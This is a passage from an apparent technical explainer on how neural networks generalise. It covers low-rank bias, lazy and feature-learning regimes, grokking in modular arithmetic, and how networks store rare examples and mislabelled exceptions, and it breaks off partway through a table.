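Gradient descent can favour a table of low rank over one with small numbers. An earlier conjecture was that it finds the table with the smallest sum of singular values. When Arora and colleagues supplied too few entries for minimising that sum to recover the table, their networks found tables with a larger sum but a lower effective rank, which measures how evenly the sum is spread over the singular values. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes a problem in which gradient descent drives this sum and every similar measure of size towards infinity while reducing the rank.

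A preference for low rank can conflict with the preference for a small weight norm that weight decay creates. Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 in the top right and bottom left, 0 in the bottom right and an unknown entry in the top left. If the unknown entry is 0, the singular values are 1 and 1. If it is 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the table has a much larger norm but is much closer to rank one.

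The low-rank tendency does not come only from gradient descent. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, drew 4,096 random networks at each of several depths and measured the effective rank of the similarities between inputs in the last hidden layer. The rank fell as they added layers, both with and without ReLU. They found the same ordering by depth after training with five optimisers, and also when they kept the best of 100,000 random draws, although the networks chosen this way did not fit the data perfectly. Shallow networks still ended with a higher rank when they started from the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network.

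Huh and colleagues added depth without changing what a network can compute, by replacing each layer with several layers that have no activation function between them. This raised the accuracy of a small image network on CIFAR100 from 57.0% to 63.5% with an expansion factor of four, but only to 61.5% with a factor of eight. On ImageNet, a factor of two raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 8-layer AlexNet and 0.4 points for an 18-layer network, but lowered it for networks with 34 or more layers. Deep networks also had difficulty fitting high-rank targets.

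Few deep random networks fit Peleg and Hein's training images, and low rank may help explain why. A network that maps all its inputs to nearly the same features tends to give them all the same answer, so it rarely fits a training set with two equally common labels. Peleg and Hein took the low share of fits as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions, but that share alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

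In *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues found that small batches, high learning rates and strong weight decay also push a network's weights towards low rank. Peleg and Hein used batches of two images but no weight decay.

### Networks that barely move from their starting weights

Width also affects how far each weight has to move. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of k hidden units and divides by √k, and its weights start at about 1. To raise the network's output by 1, gradient descent moves each weight by about 1/(2√k), which is 0.05 for 100 units and 0.005 for 10,000. In a very wide network, the hidden units barely change, so training mostly adjusts how the network combines the features it started with.

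Researchers call this the lazy regime. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are. The similarity measure is the neural tangent kernel, which is determined by the architecture and the network's starting weights. A lazy network therefore predicts from similarity to its training examples, like the example-storing learner in the first section. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the hidden units change substantially to suit the task.

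Width, learning rate and the scale of the starting weights together decide the regime, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). The effect of scale is visible in the two-weight network from the previous section, where training changed the first weight by only about 5% when it started at 3 but more than tripled it when it started at 0.3. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in networks of ordinary width, where making the output smaller promotes feature learning and making it larger produces lazy training. With even smaller starting weights, networks often learn the parts of a task one after another, as in the growth of singular values.

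Small starting weights can help a network generalise to inputs unlike those it has seen. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports an experiment with a version of XOR whose inputs lie on a curved surface, with part of the surface left out of training. Only the networks with small starting weights gave correct answers on that part. They learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, and a network with 100 hidden units learned the same simple projection of the inputs as one with four.

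*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the two regimes as ends of a continuum and shows that, for some tasks, intermediate settings generalise better than either end. There is also some disagreement about where feature learning stops. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that infinitely wide networks still learn features if we define features by the correlations between data points, even though individual weights stay close to their starting values.

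Feature learning may offer little advantage when examples are scarce. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared trained networks with the corresponding fixed kernels. On two tasks using artificial functions that depend on a few features of the input, the networks did far better than the kernels, but only after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR10, networks and kernels did about equally well up to about 10,000 examples.

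The amount of feature learning was also a poor guide to accuracy. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, the kernel changed in much the same way whether the labels were correct or shuffled. On one of the artificial tasks, the kernel changed more with correct labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. This difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, but the test error barely changed.

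These results suggest that feature learning is not the main reason wider networks did better in Peleg and Hein's experiments, whose width comparisons used at most 128 images. The evidence is indirect, because the tasks were different and Peleg and Hein did not report how far the hidden features moved.

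## Why do some networks memorise first and find the rule later?

During training, a network can also move from one perfect fit of its training examples to another. In some experiments, it fits those examples early, does no better than guessing on other inputs for a long time, and then reaches nearly perfect test accuracy. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables.

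### Filling in a table

In modular addition, sums wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. The table for addition modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums. Power and colleagues trained a network on a random share of a table and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its size or order.

Their best-known result is for division modulo 97, with half of the table in the training data. The network fitted almost all the training examples within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Test loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it fell.

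The network receives numbers only as symbols, so division modulo 97 is the same problem as subtraction modulo 96, apart from calculations involving zero. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 5 are 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. Multiplying 4 by 3 gives 12, which is 2 modulo 5. Adding their exponents, 2 and 3, gives 5, which is 1 modulo 4, and 2¹ is also 2. The network therefore can't distinguish multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 5 from addition modulo 4. In the experiments, division and subtraction needed about the same amount of data.

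The delay depends heavily on the share of the table in the training data. For a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that each one-point cut in that share between 30% and 25% raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. The median was therefore five to eight times as long at 25% as at 30%. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose at more nearly the same time. Networks trained on one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

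Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to the training setup. But the well-known division run used no weight decay, so grokking does not always require it.

### The rule that one network learned

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a network adds after it has generalised. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, with weight decay, on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, or about 3,800 examples. The network fitted these examples quickly and generalised after around 10,000 passes through them. The trained network adds numbers by combining rotations around a circle.

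1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113.
2. It combines the angles for a and b with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A full turn returns to the same point, so the sum wraps round automatically.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
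4. It adds up the cosines for several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With only one, it would be hard to reliably tell the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer gets a total of about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

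To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. They then used the same method on earlier stages of training.

| Phase | Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network fitted the training sums without the five frequencies |
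| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network came to depend on the frequencies for its training answers, while its test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weight norm dropped sharply and so did the test loss |

The jump in test accuracy was therefore much more sudden than the learning behind it. The networks had already learned the rotation method before the jump, which coincided with the removal of the memorised answers. These networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

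### Why weight decay can favour the rule

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises the examples and one that computes the rule.

1. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, or logit. With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent keeps raising the correct answer's logit, and with it the weights, after a perfect fit.
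2. Weight decay pushes the weights down, and training settles where the two effects balance.
3. If one circuit produces the same logits as the other with a smaller weight norm, it is more efficient, and it is stronger when training settles.
4. The memorising circuit forms faster, so the network uses it first.
5. The rule circuit forms slowly. If it is more efficient, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. Test accuracy then rises.

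Varma and colleagues tested this logic in a simulation where the two circuits were fixed lookup tables and gradient descent adjusted only their strengths. The simulation produced grokking when the rule was both more efficient and slower to learn. The test loss stayed high when they made the rule less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they made both circuits equally fast to learn.

A circuit that implements a rule needs the same weight norm however many examples it covers, while a memorising circuit has to grow with nearly every new example. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. As an invented example, suppose that to produce a given lead in the logits, the memorising circuit needs 2 units of squared weight norm per example and the rule needs 3,000 in total. The critical size would then be 1,500 examples.

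| Training examples | Squared norm of the list | Squared norm of the rule | Favoured by weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | List |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Neither |
| 3,800 | 7,600 | 3,000 | Rule |

The critical size is calculated in the same way as the break-even in bits, but with squared weight norm in place of bits. Making weight decay ten times stronger multiplies the penalties on the memorised solution and on the rule by ten, so the critical size stays at 1,500. Stronger weight decay can still change how long the network takes to switch.

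Near the threshold, a network may use one circuit or a mixture. At 1,600 examples, the list needs a squared norm of 3,200 to produce the full lead, and the rule needs 3,000. Suppose each circuit supplies half of the lead. If doubling a circuit's weights doubles its output, half the output needs a quarter of the squared norm. The mixture then needs only 800 + 750 = 1,550, less than either circuit alone. If doubling the weights quadruples the output, as in a network with two layers, half the output needs half the squared norm. The mixture then needs 3,100, which is more than the rule alone.

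### Testing the critical size

Varma and colleagues first measured the weight norm each of the two circuits needed to produce the same logits, using addition modulo 113. In networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, the norm rose with the number of examples. In networks that had learned the rotation method, it was the same at every dataset size. Both norms varied considerably between random initialisations.

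Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned the rule from the whole table and continued training them on a small part of it. The smaller dataset was consistent with the rule, and the networks fit the training data perfectly throughout. But when the dataset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. The threshold also did not depend on weight decay for most of the other arithmetic tables they tested.

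Partial generalisation was harder to find. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six settled at intermediate test accuracy, one of which reached 83%. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory also allowed for networks that use only one circuit. Many other runs paused partway before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 sums, test accuracy stayed at around 55% for 10 million passes through the data and then rose to 100%.

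The exact threshold depends on the course of training. Networks that started from the full rule reached a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical size oversimplified. They also consider their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. They suggest that gradient descent may have a similar effect without weight decay, but did not test this.

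The theory's main strength is that Varma and colleagues made its predictions before running the experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes ungrokking and partial generalisation as confirmed predictions of the theory.

### Critical sizes for text

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for thresholds in dataset size on text as well as arithmetic. They define "critical data size" as the smallest number of examples with which a network fits its training data and also reaches a chosen test accuracy.

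On addition modulo 113, a one-layer transformer memorised its training sums within 500 steps at every dataset size. With 2,000 sums, it needed about 3,500 steps to generalise, and with more sums, the number of steps fell to about 500. With 1,500 or fewer, test accuracy did not reach 50%. The number of sums needed to generalise depends partly on how long training lasts, since Varma and colleagues' run with 1,532 sums generalised after about 18 million passes.

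Zhu and colleagues produced grokking in a small transformer trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They multiplied its starting weights by 10 and used weak weight decay. The network fitted its training reviews early, but its accuracy on new reviews stayed at about 50%, which is chance, until around 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%.

The change with dataset size was more gradual for reviews than for sums. Test accuracy on film reviews rose from about 67% with few reviews to about 80% with more, so the network learned something even from the smaller sets. On Yelp reviews of businesses, using a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by only about five points. Generalisation also shifted from slow to fast on a set of questions about medical research, but with more fluctuation.

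Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks had to train on more film reviews to reach the same accuracy, unlike the wider networks that Peleg and Hein trained on small sets of pictures. Zhu and colleagues used unusually large starting weights and trained on one task from scratch, and they do not expect the result to hold for ordinary large language models.

### How long the delay lasts

An earlier explanation of grokking centres on the size of the starting weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against weight norm. The training loss is typically L-shaped, low at every norm above a certain point, while the test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its examples quickly, then generalise later as its weight norm slowly falls into that middle range. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on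 images, text and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic tables.

If nothing else acts on the weights, their norm shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step, so Zhu and colleagues estimate the delay as

ln(starting norm / norm at which the network generalises) / decay per step

In their film review experiment, the decay per step was 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001. At that rate, undoing the tenfold increase in the starting weights would take ln 10 / 0.00001, or about 230,000 steps. The jump came at around 350,000 steps, the same order of magnitude as this rough estimate.

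Adding weight decay to the earlier two-pixel copying layer produces the same delay. The layer's first output should equal the first pixel, and its weights for that output start at 0.3 and −0.5. Training on (1, 0) brings the first weight within 0.01 of the correct value, 1, after about 40 steps. The gradient never changes the second weight, so the output for (0, 1) is still −0.5 when it should be 0. Weight decay of 0.001 shrinks that weight by only 0.01% per step, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 23,000 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay, it takes about 230,000.

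Weight decay helps here because the correct second weight is 0. If the correct output were the sum of the two pixels, the second weight would have to be 1, and further training on this example would never reach that value.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that a simple regression model of this general kind can overfit early, generalise badly for a long time and eventually reach an error as small as we like. They also bounded the delay in terms of the training settings, and showed that adjusting those settings can lengthen or remove it. Their experiments suggest that the bounds also describe some networks with activation functions. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. They also caused it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs.

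*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proved that, for a broad class of losses, training with weak weight decay has two phases. First, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay until they fit the training data. Then, after a time inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, they start to drift towards a smaller norm while still fitting the data. In the earlier network that copies its input when ab = 1, this drift doesn't change the answers. In a larger network, weights that fit the training data equally well may give different answers on new inputs, in which case the drift can change test accuracy.

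### Grokking while the weights grow

A shrinking weight norm cannot explain every case of delayed generalisation. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on 90% of the 529 sums modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The test loss fell long after the training loss, and the weight norm rose during training.

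One explanation for the delay is that the network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and only later learns new ones. In the main example used to support this, the correct output is half the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. The network's initial features suit weighted sums much better than squares, so it fits the training examples largely with a weighted sum, and its test loss rises. Later, the hidden units align with the weighted sum that determines the correct output, and the test loss falls.

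A network should memorise first and find the rule later only when it has a moderate number of examples. With D inputs, the number of examples needed to learn a square grows like D² for a network with fixed features, but roughly like D for one that learns features. Ignoring constant factors, that means between 100 and 10,000 examples for 100 inputs. With fewer, the network never finds the rule, and with many more, the training and test losses fall together.

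Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by scaling the network's output while keeping the starting weights the same size. A large scale, which keeps the features fixed for longer, lengthened the delay. A small scale removed it, including for handwritten digits and for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. On this account, large starting weights cause grokking because they keep the features fixed, and other ways of keeping them fixed have the same effect.

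The account does not predict exactly how many examples or training steps the transition needs. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking with optimisers such as Adam remains poorly understood, and suggest that weight decay may speed up the transition by forcing the features to change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that weight norm and grokking are often correlated, but that it is unclear whether one causes the other.

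### Rounding errors that stop learning

Many networks fail to grok without weight decay, even though grokking may not require it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

A network normally turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e to the power of each logit by the total for all the answers. Suppose there are two answers and the correct one's logit is 17 higher. The other answer's term is then e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, times the correct answer's term. Computers commonly store numbers with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish 1.00000004 from 1, so the calculated loss is exactly zero and the example no longer pushes up the correct answer's logit. With 64-bit numbers, this happens only at a lead of about 37.

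Once the network fits the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends to push the logits towards this limit. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates came to consist mostly of scaling up all the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Weight decay counteracts this scaling.

They tested the explanation in three ways, all without weight decay.

- They did the softmax calculation with 64-bit numbers. Networks went on improving for longer, although on the smallest training sets they still did not generalise.
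- They replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly. For logits of 9 and −9, softmax gives the second answer a probability of about 0.00000002, while the new function gives it about 0.01. Networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113, which had stayed at chance before, now grokked, and their weight norm rose as they did.
- They removed the part of each update that only scales the logits. Networks then generalised quickly, without the long delay.

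How the numbers are encoded also affects whether a network memorises first. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own input unit, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

Rounding may also explain some apparent evidence about grokking without weight decay. Earlier work linked grokking to sudden spikes in the loss, known as slingshots. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that these spikes disappear in 64-bit training.

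### Slow movement with no barrier

Another explanation compares a network that has memorised its examples to glass. When a liquid cools quickly, its molecules lose the ability to move before they can settle into their most stable arrangement, and afterwards they rearrange very slowly. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that fast training does the same to a network's weights. The network reaches a low training loss so quickly that it gets stuck in a poor solution, where the gradients are too small to move it far.

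Researchers used a version of the Wang-Landau method to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on half of the 4,489 sums modulo 67, with weights limited to roughly the range that normal training reaches. At low training loss, most of the volume belonged to networks that generalised well, and no barrier of very small volume separated them from the memorising ones.

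On these tasks, a typical fit generalises better than the one gradient descent finds first, which is the reverse of Peleg and Hein's result on 16 images. Zhang and colleagues' result also depends on the task. No network learned the formula x³ + xy² + y, and the fits that took up most of the volume did not generalise on it either.

Zhang and colleagues then built an optimiser called WanD, which adds random noise and pushes the network away from levels of training loss it has often visited. Without weight decay, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps, as quickly as with AdamW (the usual optimiser with weight decay), and with almost no delay between training and test accuracy. Its weight norm rose to about 175, far above the value of 30 at which other runs avoided grokking. Generalisation on this task therefore does not require a small norm.

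They suggest measuring a circuit's efficiency by how many weights it leaves free, instead of by its norm. A rule that uses few units leaves many weights free, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about random fits. This could explain why some general solutions have larger weights than memorising ones. The explanation of the delay is less secure, because measuring volumes does not show how training moves through them. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) makes this criticism, and notes that the glass account simply attributes the delay to weak gradients.

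### Delays without memorisation

Some sudden improvements look like grokking although the network never memorises its examples. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks without activation functions, trained on data with random noise that they cannot fit exactly. The training error levels off at the best fit a rank-one matrix can give, with the test error well above it. Both errors fall abruptly when the random variation in stochastic gradient descent eventually pushes the network out of this fit and it moves to rank two. Larger networks of this type can appear to be memorising when they have learned some of the singular values they need and are stuck before learning the next one.

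According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), there is still no unified explanation of grokking. One reason may be that different causes produce similar training curves. In a simple model from *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), leftover weights on irrelevant inputs can delay or prevent good test accuracy even when the weight on the useful feature is close to its correct value. This can happen with or without weight decay.

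## Can a network learn a rule and store its exceptions at the same time?

In the grokking experiments, the rule could replace the memorised answers because it fit every training example. If some training labels break the rule, a network can fit the data perfectly only by storing those exceptions, which it can often do without losing the rule.

A small model with no hidden units can learn a rule and store an exception to it. Suppose each of 20 training examples has a feature s, which is 1 or −1 and is the intended answer, and a marker unique to that example. Nineteen labels equal s and one has the opposite sign. The model has one weight for s and one for each marker.

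Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero weights, gives s a weight of 0.86. The markers of the 19 ordinary examples each supply the missing 0.14, and the exception's marker gets a weight of 1.86 against the rule, so all 20 outputs match their labels. A new example has a marker that wasn't in the training data, so that marker's weight is still zero and the output is 0.86 × s, which has the right sign.

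### Common patterns usually come first

All 20 examples update the weight for s, but only one updates each marker's weight, so the error the examples share shrinks 21 times as fast as the rest. For a while, the model therefore gives the rule's answer for the exception too. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the same effect in deeper networks, where shared structure gets more frequent and more consistent updates than isolated facts.

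Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave early evidence that networks learn a rule before they memorise its exceptions. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR10 with random ones. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels. The networks' functions also became much more complex at that stage, as measured by the critical sample ratio. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels without making networks worse on real ones.

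Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found that networks learn simpler common patterns before more complex ones. They trained networks on ordinary CIFAR10 pictures and tested them on pictures edited as little as possible to match another class in the average value of each pixel and the way pairs of pixels vary together. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the other class, compared with 10% expected by chance. The share later fell, often below 10%, as the networks came to depend on finer structure.

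Language models learned in a similar order. Early in training, they did best on artificial text that matched only the frequencies of single words or word parts, and slightly later on text that also matched the frequencies of pairs.

Networks do not always fit wrong labels last. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with some wrong answers, and the networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones. A three-layer network trained on handwritten digits did the same. Liu and Lu used the whole training set at every step, and suggest that each wrong label then produces a larger gradient than each correct one. Arpit and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which may explain part of the difference between the results.

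### When it pays to store a single case

Storing exceptions can improve accuracy on new inputs. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) observes that the pictures in a class come in many kinds, such as different birds in different poses, and that most kinds are rare. A network may be unable to label a kind correctly until it has seen an example.

Suppose half of all pictures are of one common kind, a quarter are spread evenly over 5 uncommon kinds (5% each), and a quarter are spread evenly over 250 very rare kinds (0.1% each). On average, a random training set of 20 pictures will contain about two of the uncommon kinds and five of the very rare kinds exactly once.

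| | Kinds seen exactly once | Share of future pictures they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon kinds | 1.9 | 9.4% |
| Very rare kinds | 4.9 | 0.5% |

Storing the labels of the uncommon kinds improves accuracy a lot, while storing the others barely improves it. A learner that has seen each kind once cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to store all the labels to get the benefit. If it instead guessed between two equally likely labels for these kinds, it would lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy.

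Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of example, and the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy in a task with ten classes.

The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled picture is the only one of its kind, the label shown is still the learner's best guess. If there are many other examples of its kind, the learner can detect the mistake from them, and storing the wrong label can do harm. The argument assumes the learner can't work out the rare cases from the others. Where a rule covers them, as in an addition table, the learner doesn't need to store them.

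Feldman and Zhang tested the argument with the memorisation scores described in the first section. Removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with scores of 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen examples lowered it by about 2.6.

They also looked for pairs in which one memorised training picture noticeably raised accuracy on one test picture of the same class. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 2.92% of its test pictures, and most of these test pictures depended on a single training picture. On CIFAR100, removing the training pictures in such pairs lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the test pictures in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

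Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. Nearly all the strongest pairs were duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, had only 35 pairs.

The stored information was not in the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR100 and retrained only its last layer on subsets, 38 examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features.

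### Addition tables with wrong answers

The line between a rule and its exceptions is clear in arithmetic but hard to draw exactly in photographs. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on half of the table for addition modulo 97, about 4,700 sums. They replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. The outcome depended on the strength of weight decay.

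| Weight decay | Accuracy on the training answers, wrong ones included | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Between about 70% and 90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Falls to chance | Reaches about 100%, then falls to chance |

Without weight decay, the network learned to add and also stored about 1,600 wrong answers. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the correct sum even where the training data had a wrong one. At 20, the weights shrank until the network lost the rule as well.

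Doshi and colleagues could locate the two abilities because units that add have weights that rise and fall regularly, as in the rotation method. They measured this regularity by splitting each unit's weights into frequencies, then dividing the sum of the fourth powers of the frequencies' strengths by the square of the sum of their squares. A unit with only one frequency scores 1, while a unit with four equally strong frequencies scores 1/4.

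In the network without weight decay, the units fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Removing the lowest-scoring units first destroyed the stored wrong answers but left accuracy on new sums high. Removing the highest-scoring units first did the reverse.

Liu and Lu found that the rule and its exceptions are less cleanly separated in networks with ReLU units. Even with 80% of the training answers wrong, they recovered almost perfect accuracy on new sums by keeping only the strongest frequency in every unit. Removing whole units helped much less, so the rule was spread across units that also stored wrong answers. The method requires knowing in advance that the rule consists of frequencies. The full network still answered new sums poorly, so a network can contain a rule that its outputs do not follow.

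*Reason to Rote* (2025) examines small language models trained from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions that combine two facts. The models still worked out the correct result when they gave a memorised wrong answer, and the stored errors depended on that calculation.

### What lets a network do both

The model with markers could store its exception because it had a separate weight for that exception. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a similar split between rule and exceptions mathematically. In the paper's model, a single weighted sum decides most labels, and a fixed share, the "facts", are random. A learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts it was shown.

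They studied kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between inputs. For a large family of kernels, what matters is equivalent to a similarity of

μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is the overlap of two inputs, which is 1 for an input with itself. Two random inputs of 400 numbers typically have an overlap of about 0.05, so ρ² is only 0.0025. The second term is therefore tiny between different examples but has its full size between an example and itself, which makes it work like a marker. The first term carries the rule.

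With 10% facts and 2.2 examples per input dimension, a purely linear learner could not both recall the facts and predict the rule well, whatever penalty Farné and colleagues put on its weights. A kernel based on ReLU recalled nearly all the facts and still predicted the rule well. A kernel based on erf, a smooth function similar to tanh, did not do both well. The ratio of the erf kernel's second term to its first is about a quarter of the ReLU kernel's.

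When tuned for the rule alone with squared error, all three learners had the same 20.8% error, close to the lowest possible 20.1%, so they differ only when recall counts too. In a CIFAR10 version of the task, deeper networks that learned their own features memorised the facts and predicted the rule better than fixed kernels did.

### How far a stored mistake spreads

Stored exceptions can affect how a network handles other inputs. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies learners that fit wrong labels perfectly by how much this harms their other predictions. The table shows a common form of the tempered case for a two-class task in which 10% of labels are wrong.

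| Type of harm | Error on new examples, 10% mislabelled | Error on correctly labelled new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | About 10%, the lowest possible | About 0% |
| Tempered | About 18% | About 10% |
| Catastrophic | About 50% | About 50% |

The tempered figures match those of a learner that has plenty of training examples and copies the label of the most similar one. If a share ε of labels is wrong, the copied label is wrong with probability ε. The copied label disagrees with a new example's label when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability of this is 2ε(1 − ε), or 18% here, where ε is 10%.

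Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* that some deep networks reach the same figure when the wrong labels are scattered at random. The result applies to networks with binary weights and at least 16 layers, and it covers both the smallest network that fits the data and one chosen at random from all those that fit. A preference for small networks therefore does not remove the harm from fitting wrong labels.

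The theorem applies only when there are many more than d² log₂ d examples, where d is the number of input bits, so it does not cover very small datasets. For 100 bits, d² log₂ d is about 66,000. *Deep lifts* (2026) extends the analysis of random fits to numerical predictions and to wrong labels chosen by an adversary, and again finds an error that does not shrink to zero as examples are added.

For small datasets, the number of input dimensions matters more. Harel and colleagues note that the existing proofs of benign behaviour all require more input dimensions than examples, while other work had proved tempered behaviour for one-dimensional inputs. If a network with one-dimensional inputs joins neighbouring examples with straight segments, a wrong label spoils the answers up to halfway to the neighbour on each side. With 20 evenly spaced examples, that is about a twentieth of the input range.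 In high dimensions, a new input usually has little overlap with the mislabelled example, so the damage can stay small.

Thirty photographs of 784 pixels each meet the condition on dimensions, and four examples of three bits each do not, but the proofs also make other assumptions about the data. The starting weights matter too. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proves that, as the number of examples grows, a wide enough two-layer network can get close to benign behaviour even in a fixed dimension, if its starting weights confine each correction to a small area.

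Doshi and colleagues found that when the training data contained few sums or very many wrong answers, the network fitted all of it but did no better than chance on new sums.

### One wrong label among four

In a very small dataset, a wrong label can make the data fit a different rule. Suppose someone mislabels 110 as 0 in the four-example puzzle, so only 101 is labelled 1. The intended rule, "copy the first bit", now needs an exception, but several other formulas fit all four labels.

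| Candidate | Formula length | 001 | 010 | 100 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
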